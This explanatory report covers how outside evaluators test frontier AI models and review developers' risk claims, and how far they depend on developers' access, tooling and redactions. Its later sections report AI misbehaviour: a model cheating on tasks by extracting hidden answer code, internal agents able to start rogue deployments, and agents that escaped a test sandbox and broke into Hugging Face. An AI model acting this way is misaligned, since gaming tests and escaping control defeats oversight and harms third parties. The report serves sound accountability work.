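# When AI auditors must rely on the audited developer's own access and tooling

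## What does an outside evaluator depend on the developer for?

In an external evaluation, people who do not work for an AI developer test its model or check its claims about the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cite these evaluations when they release a model. Governments and customers read them to learn whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or whether it deceives its users. In much of this work, the evaluator gives the model tasks, records what it does and scores the results.

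Non-profits do much of the outside evaluation of AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research studies whether they scheme. Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan concentrate on hacking and on ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has linked nine countries and the European Union since November 2024, has published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). University researchers test models too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users.

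The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, on their own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone who has enough hardware can run a copy and watch everything it does. The list of evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has fifteen entries, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with a developer. The three with no company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, which are Chinese families of open-weight models.

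In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test runs on. They coded twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and most of the cases involve small teams that rely on cloud credits and foreign institutes. But the distinction also applies reasonably well to closed models, as when METR writes the tasks and OpenAI runs the model.

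### Four kinds of access

The vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and most later writers have followed them.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to ask a model 500 virology questions and grade the answers.

Grey-box access also lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals, such as its written reasoning or the probability it gave to each word. Having the probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words.

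White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or run computations on the model's weights and activations, the intermediate values it produces while processing a prompt. For example, the evaluator can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The evaluator can then use them to search systematically for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, instead of guessing as a black-box tester must.

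Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training methods, data, internal test results and staff, rather than the model itself. An evaluator who can search the training data can check whether it contains the test questions. If it does, a high score may reflect little more than memorization.

Writers classify some kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on examples that the evaluator supplies) as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box unless the evaluator can also rewrite the formula that training optimises, and Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box.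 A reader who learns only that an evaluator "had grey-box access" therefore knows rather little about what that access included.

Casper and colleagues object to black-box testing because the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so testers miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors that ordinary test sets do not trigger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, with results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how that system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over reading documents only if the system behind the interface is the one the public will use, and with a closed model the evaluator usually has to trust the developer about that.

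### Four interfaces

In practice, access arrives through particular pieces of software, each of which the developer configures.

| Interface | What the evaluator gets | What the developer decides | What the evaluator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| API: a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers by program | Answers; sometimes written reasoning, probabilities or a version that does not refuse | Model version, filters, rate limits, length of the test window, retention of prompts | Which model answered each request; filters or instructions that act on the server |
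| Sandbox: a sealed computing environment where a model can run commands | A record of what the model does on realistic tasks | Recommended tools and settings; in its own sandboxes, network rules and permissions | How the model behaves inside the developer's live systems |
| Logs: records of answers, reasoning and incidents | Transcripts, reasoning traces, incident reports | What to record, how long to keep it, which entries to share and in what form | Events that nobody recorded or that the developer left out |
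| Fine-tuning service: further training on the evaluator's examples | A modified model to query | Permitted training methods, filters on the examples, size of the job | Whether training ran as requested; the resulting weights |

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's API. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used one to reach the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which is more access than evaluators usually get. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators face very low rate limits, updates in the middle of a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers that swap in a weaker or compressed model at busy times without notice. Evaluators have few ways to detect such a swap. Low rate limits also make results less precise, since an evaluator who planned 400 runs and completes only 100 before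 access ends has twice the sampling error. The access period can itself be short. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

The evaluator also depends on the developer's data retention setting, which is less obvious. The developer's servers receive everything the evaluator sends, including secret test questions. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers zero data retention "where needed". Brundage and colleagues found that developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, and training a model on the questions spoils them for every later test.

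Evaluators depend only partly on the developer for sandboxes. They can run their own and call the model through the API, which lets them see every command it issues. They still have to choose a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and decides when it may retry, and this choice can change the score a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. So OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible advice, since a poor harness makes a model look weaker and safer than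 it is, but it also means that the company being evaluated helps set up the evaluation.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to its internal sandboxes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluation still consists of testing model versions through an API, with no access to the systems where the company's own agents work. An evaluator can learn from an API that a model is good at escaping from sandboxes, but someone has to examine the developer's own sandboxes to learn whether the model could escape from them.

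Evaluators' access to logs has changed quickly. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI says METR and Apollo began using it with GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR had it again for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators still get logs of what models do inside the company less often. METR learned of incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's monitoring caught them and OpenAI chose to share them.

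Fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a lot about them, and a little training can bring that knowledge out. Few outsiders get to fine-tune a closed model, and sometimes the developer does the training itself. Before it released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then asked outside assessors to review the method. It reasoned that few organisations beyond the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such work. The assessors saw records of the test runs and their advice changed the final procedure, but OpenAI made the measurements itself.

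### Identity, integrity, completeness

Model identity is whether the model tested is the one the audit's conclusion is about. The most common failure is probably carelessness. When a reader asked which variant METR had tested for its GPT-5 report, Sato, of METR, said it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that this would have been good to specify. Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper on access, warn that a model may also change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluator describes a model the public never receives.

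Integrity is whether the answers and logs shown to the evaluator are what the system produced. It can fail even when the right model is running. For example, server software might add a hidden instruction that makes the model more cautious, or replace the raw reasoning with a tidy summary, and the transcript would still look plausible to the evaluator.

Completeness, meaning whether the developer left out anything relevant, is the hardest of these for an outsider to check because there is nothing to test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors take company statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. They expect auditors to catch most concealment only at a level that requires white-box access and the authority to examine any part of the company, which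 they consider not yet feasible.

Buck, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, describes a dilemma for evaluators who notice a gap in what they have seen. If they make their best guess about what is missing, any developer doing worse than they would guess gains by keeping quiet, but if they assume the worst, their ratings stop being believable. When the project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind took this as a reason to trust the ratings less.

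The developer may also choose the tests and control publication. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. In that account, the developer decides what is meaningful and necessary. A test can still find weaknesses under these conditions. When UK AISI examined the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries, and the institute's experts still found a single attack that worked across all of them. But such a test doesn't show how the safeguards would perform on queries that OpenAI did not think of. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' reports for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. Terms differ between companies and have changed from year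 to year.

### One result, from prompt to published sentence

Take an imaginary evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can break into a defended computer network without human help.

1. The developer sends the evaluator a key to an API and states that the model behind it is the one it will release. The evaluator takes the developer's word on identity.
2. The evaluator writes a prompt describing the network and sends it. The developer has said that it switched off the filters that block hacking requests and that its server adds no instructions. The evaluator takes its word on integrity.
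3. The model replies with commands, and the evaluator's own sandbox executes them. Here nobody's word is necessary. The evaluator built the network and can see whether the intruder got in.
4. After forty attempts the model has succeeded six times. The evaluator reads the reasoning behind the other thirty-four to find out whether the model was failing, refusing or holding back on purpose. The developer has stated that this text is raw, and that training did not teach the model to keep its intentions out of it. The evaluator takes its word on both.
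5. Six in forty may not be the model's best. The evaluator asks whether the developer's own tests produced anything higher, and the developer says no. The evaluator takes its word on completeness.
6. The evaluator drafts a report, and the developer removes a paragraph as confidential. The evaluator knows what was in it. Readers have to take the evaluator's word that the cut made no difference.
7. The published sentence reads: "The model cannot reliably break into defended networks on its own." Readers apply it to the product they can buy that week and to the updates that follow, and for these they rely on the developer again.

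At five of the seven steps, the evaluator's transcript would have looked much the same if the developer had said something false, whether deliberately or by mistake. This does not imply that the developer lied.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and its report is open about this. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still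 concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, according to METR, which says the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

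### Making facts and reviewing them

The imaginary evaluator produced a new fact, six successes in forty, but much outside work doesn't produce new facts. Buck separates fact generation from evidence analysis, in which an assessor judges whether what a developer has supplied or published supports the developer's conclusion. He counts dangerous-capability tests and security break-in tests as fact generation. Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' written reasoning was evidence analysis, as was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He finds it strange that writers on AI auditing so often fail to distinguish the two, since they require different skills and perhaps different organisations.

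An evaluator who runs its own tests relies on the developer for the conditions of the test, while a reviewer relies on it for the facts themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which checks part of an Anthropic risk report, was based on a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The Anthropic report drew substantially on evidence that the public cannot see, such as internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. For its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) had an unredacted copy. It assessed the version dated February 11 and then a revision it received on March 3, which Anthropic had yet to publish. A reviewed document may differ from the published one, just as a tested model may differ from the released one, so METR undertook to update its review if the public text was materially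 different.

API queries can't show an outsider how a company trained a model or what its agents did last month, so review is no less important than testing. Buck expects that only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk assessment should come from third parties, with the company reporting the rest.

Many evaluations combine the evaluator's own findings with the developer's statements. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising METR's confidence that the GPT-5 results were not misleading. METR produced the test scores itself, but its confidence in them rested partly on statements it could not check. In such cases an assessor can draw a public conclusion from private facts without reporting those facts, which Buck calls "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult. This lets developers share more,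 but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the developer's candour.

### Access and money

Fees matter to an auditor's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline, including METR, which is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. METR still accepts access and tokens from developers, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

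An evaluator that takes no fees may still need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model before release. Brundage and colleagues argue that fixing the fee regardless of the findings does not remove the pressure on an auditor who suspects that future work or continued access depends on them. Adan and colleagues describe a similar pressure on researchers who rely on industry infrastructure, which can discourage them from pursuing unwelcome findings even if no one at the company asks them to hold back. Government institutes have public budgets and do not depend on fees, but they too have mostly tested unreleased models because developers volunteered them.

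This dependence matters less to an evaluator that has other work it could do. Buck reports that Redwood does not rely much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The loss would be much more serious for an organisation whose main business is testing models before release, regardless of how it pays its staff.

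## On what terms have AI companies let evaluators in?

In 2023 and 2024, outside testing of unreleased models was rare and informal. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and in the first half of 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes these tests as informal pilots, for which the companies gave some non-public access and computing credits. It also quotes an earlier statement that to judge GPT-4 reliably, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, and it had managed neither. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from AI Lab Watch, METR seemed to have had no special access since Claude 2, and other evaluators had little. Many people in AI safety nonetheless believed that METR had a standing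 arrangement with the big developers.

By August 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5, the terms were formal enough to include redactions. Sato listed what METR removed from the public report: details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. The missing checklist wording is still a drawback, because METR's confidence in its results rested partly on OpenAI's reassuring answers, and readers can't see exactly what METR asked.

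### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models might, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a stated scope. It then asked METR for an outside review, which METR (2025) published in October.

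Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the redactions removed anything important. METR also received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which is much more than a tester with only an API key gets. It had some evidence of its own as well, because it had already measured time horizons for several Claude models, though not for this review.

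But Anthropic had chosen the risk, built the argument and decided which internal materials to hand over. METR could ask about gaps it noticed. METR conceded that its practices in this review would not withstand a developer trying to game them. A company acting in bad faith could share only the memos that support its case, or prepare its staff for interviews, and a reviewer reading drafts would probably not find out.

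Anthropic and METR both revised their documents during the review. This helps if the aim is a better report, but it can also hide how much the two sides disagreed at the start. If a company fixes every weakness its reviewer finds, it gets a favourable review and the public never sees the first draft.

In 2026, METR published a separate review of each version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. An appendix explains how the reviews differed, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed by revising the report. METR (2026) also gave a second opinion on each of the report's five redactions and drew on preliminary results from several of its own unreleased evaluations.

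The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that its own earlier research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating any of it.

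METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because evidence from after Opus 4.6's release supported the conclusion, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR recommends reading its original review rather than the updated one because the original covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

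The May review also shows that counting redactions can miss withheld evidence, because a company that summarises private data in a sentence has nothing to redact. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but much of the report's evidence was private, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR knew more than a reader of the report could, since it had seen some of the private evidence through other collaborations with Anthropic, but it saw that evidence by chance, not because it had a right to.

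### Four companies at once

In all of these reviews, METR responded to a document the developer had written. METR had much more say over the scope of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

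METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. It concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

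None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR regards as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it candidly lists the reasons.

Any company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its non-public information. The public knows of four participants but can't know whether any others joined and left. The companies most likely to leave are those with the most to hide. If a company with poor monitoring withdraws after reading its private report, the published findings may all be true and still make the industry look safer than it is.

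The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and a number of details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. The report states at the top that no other redacted information was important to the conclusions. This is METR's judgement, and readers can't use the locations of the other cuts to check it, because those cuts aren't marked.

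METR also left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It gives this as an example of how its need for good relationships with companies affected its work, though any careful editor would cut such claims. The report would be biased if METR kept flattering claims with equally weak support, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

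### Moving in

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR tried a small version of this in early 2026, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee started. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and METR reports that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, involving one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A weakness of short visits is that the evaluators may be gone by the time the company makes repairs.

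In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

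Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, reports that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations could matter as much as the equipment, since an evaluator who hears about a failed experiment knows to ask for the data.

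METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance. Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026, in Ukrainian) gives as examples customer data, material covered by lawyer–client privilege and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

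Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories, and it benefits from reading them broadly, so the narrow list offers less protection. METR's main defence is its right to complain. If METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, Anthropic risks criticism for making one, but the public still doesn't get the information.

Anthropic has also said what it looks for in evaluators. One criterion is expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share the goals its developers are training into it. Another is independence, which means evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is fairly easy to check, but operational independence is harder to define when an evaluator works in the company's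 office on a company laptop.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI. Having several evaluators would help guard against one being too friendly, provided that their findings can be compared. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make comparison difficult and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights.

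Anthropic's reason for this set-up is that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That worry has some basis, since every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place someone could steal them from. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole an API key for public models in one and systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

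### What Anthropic redacted

On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. On November 5, it published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much deeper access for this study than for its reviews in 2025 and early 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

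METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them significantly, and it used that right to add a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

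METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

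Someone who had only these figures could defend almost any view between "barely faster" and "nearly three times as fast". METR settled on about twice as fast after also seeing the redacted evidence. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Publishing the redacted evidence would not necessarily have settled the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. But that ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem, because other experts need to see the evidence to judge it for themselves. A summary from METR would have lost little if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

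Anthropic also influenced the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows about the change only because METR reported it.

The redaction right in this assessment was also wider than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, which covers only narrow categories set in advance. METR's team started work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

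| Engagement | What METR saw | The developer's power over publication | What METR told, or may tell, readers about missing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | The model, its written reasoning, answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report | Which kinds of material it had removed |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, private data on AI use and monitoring | No approval right, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | A note only if a cut was highly relevant to the conclusions |
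| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Interviews, internal data, the private risk report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | That most of the best evidence was missing, with a table describing it |
| Standing access, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; redactions within set categories that Anthropic interprets | Whether it considers a redaction justified |

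The research assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions, which sound like a milder term than a veto. Blocking a whole report would probably hurt a company a lot once an evaluator has reviewed its earlier ones, since people would notice that one was missing. Redacting a paragraph attracts much less attention. Evaluators negotiating terms should probably worry at least as much about what the company can redact, and who decides, as about whether it can block the whole report.

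### Just under two

The deeper access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private writing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

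METR examined the unpublished figures and found that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could just as easily imagine 1.3, and would not know that the company thought the figure could plausibly have passed two already. The sentence shows no sign of redaction, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

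The difference also matters for how the company judges its own risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The case for letting evaluators read private drafts is fairly strong here, because an outsider testing the models through an API could have measured their skill at research tasks but not how sure Anthropic was of what it had written.

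### Is METR too close to the companies?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the November finding to "an independent monitoring group". Some critics dispute that description. Gyges (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answers "No" in the subtitle.

Gyges begins with personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's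 work, which is a sensible remedy. The case also shows how small the field is, since frontier developers often want to hire the people qualified to assess them.

The argument about money is more mixed. METR refuses cash but accepts tokens, and Gyges objects that these are the main product developers sell and could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR spun out. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR but admits to having no proof, and without proof this part of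 the argument should carry little weight.

METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, it could presumably buy its own tokens, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model or a private risk report.

Gyges's point about staffing is well supported. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks do roughly half a year of one person's work. A team of that size can investigate a well-chosen question, as the November assessment shows, but it can't monitor everything a large company does. Six embedded staff will be able to do more, but still only a small part of what Amodei's proposal describes.

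METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it simply goes easy on Anthropic. METR found the evidence in one risk report inadequate, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, and told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence on research acceleration. It has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says it stands by its conclusions after accounting for how its relationships with companies affected the work.

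In both May and November, METR found fault with Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator would do this, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. A review could distinguish between these explanations only if METR concluded that a developer's models were too dangerous to keep using, and said so over the developer's objections. That has not happened in any of these reviews, so they are better evidence of METR's candour about weak arguments than of how it would behave in such a dispute.

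Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. In her view, outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could check its judgment on difficult scientific questions, so it would matter less who METR's friends are. They could also tell competent evaluators from weak ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

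Cotra says METR came fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The acceleration assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of it. Cotra's and Anthropic's aims also conflict in a way that goodwill may not resolve. Cotra wants evidence in the open partly so that competing companies can learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, while Anthropic made its redactions to keep competitors from learning things that would speed them up. These aims are compatible when the evidence concerns, for example, how to monitor agents, but they are much harder to reconcile when it concerns how fast a company's research is going, because a rival may also learn from a useful answer what is working.

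Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority. Bank examiners work for a government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR, as Gyges stresses, is there because Anthropic invited it. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic spelled out real concessions, giving up the veto and letting METR criticise redactions, but these govern what METR may publish rather than whether it can stay.

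A voluntary arrangement probably can't stop a company from ending an evaluator's access. METR could promise to tell the public if Anthropic ended METR's access, but a company in serious trouble might accept the embarrassment. Anthropic aims to have a proposal for government support of embedded evaluators ready by December 15, 2026, according to EconoTimes. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

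## What could outsiders establish about the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 and then brought in three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI held most of the relevant records, so the outsiders had to work largely from evidence the company collected and gave them.

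### Six days and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. As is usual for METR, they took no fee but used free API credits, in this case worth about $400,000.

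The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question, which was the one most likely to turn up mitigating circumstances. It was still worth asking, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

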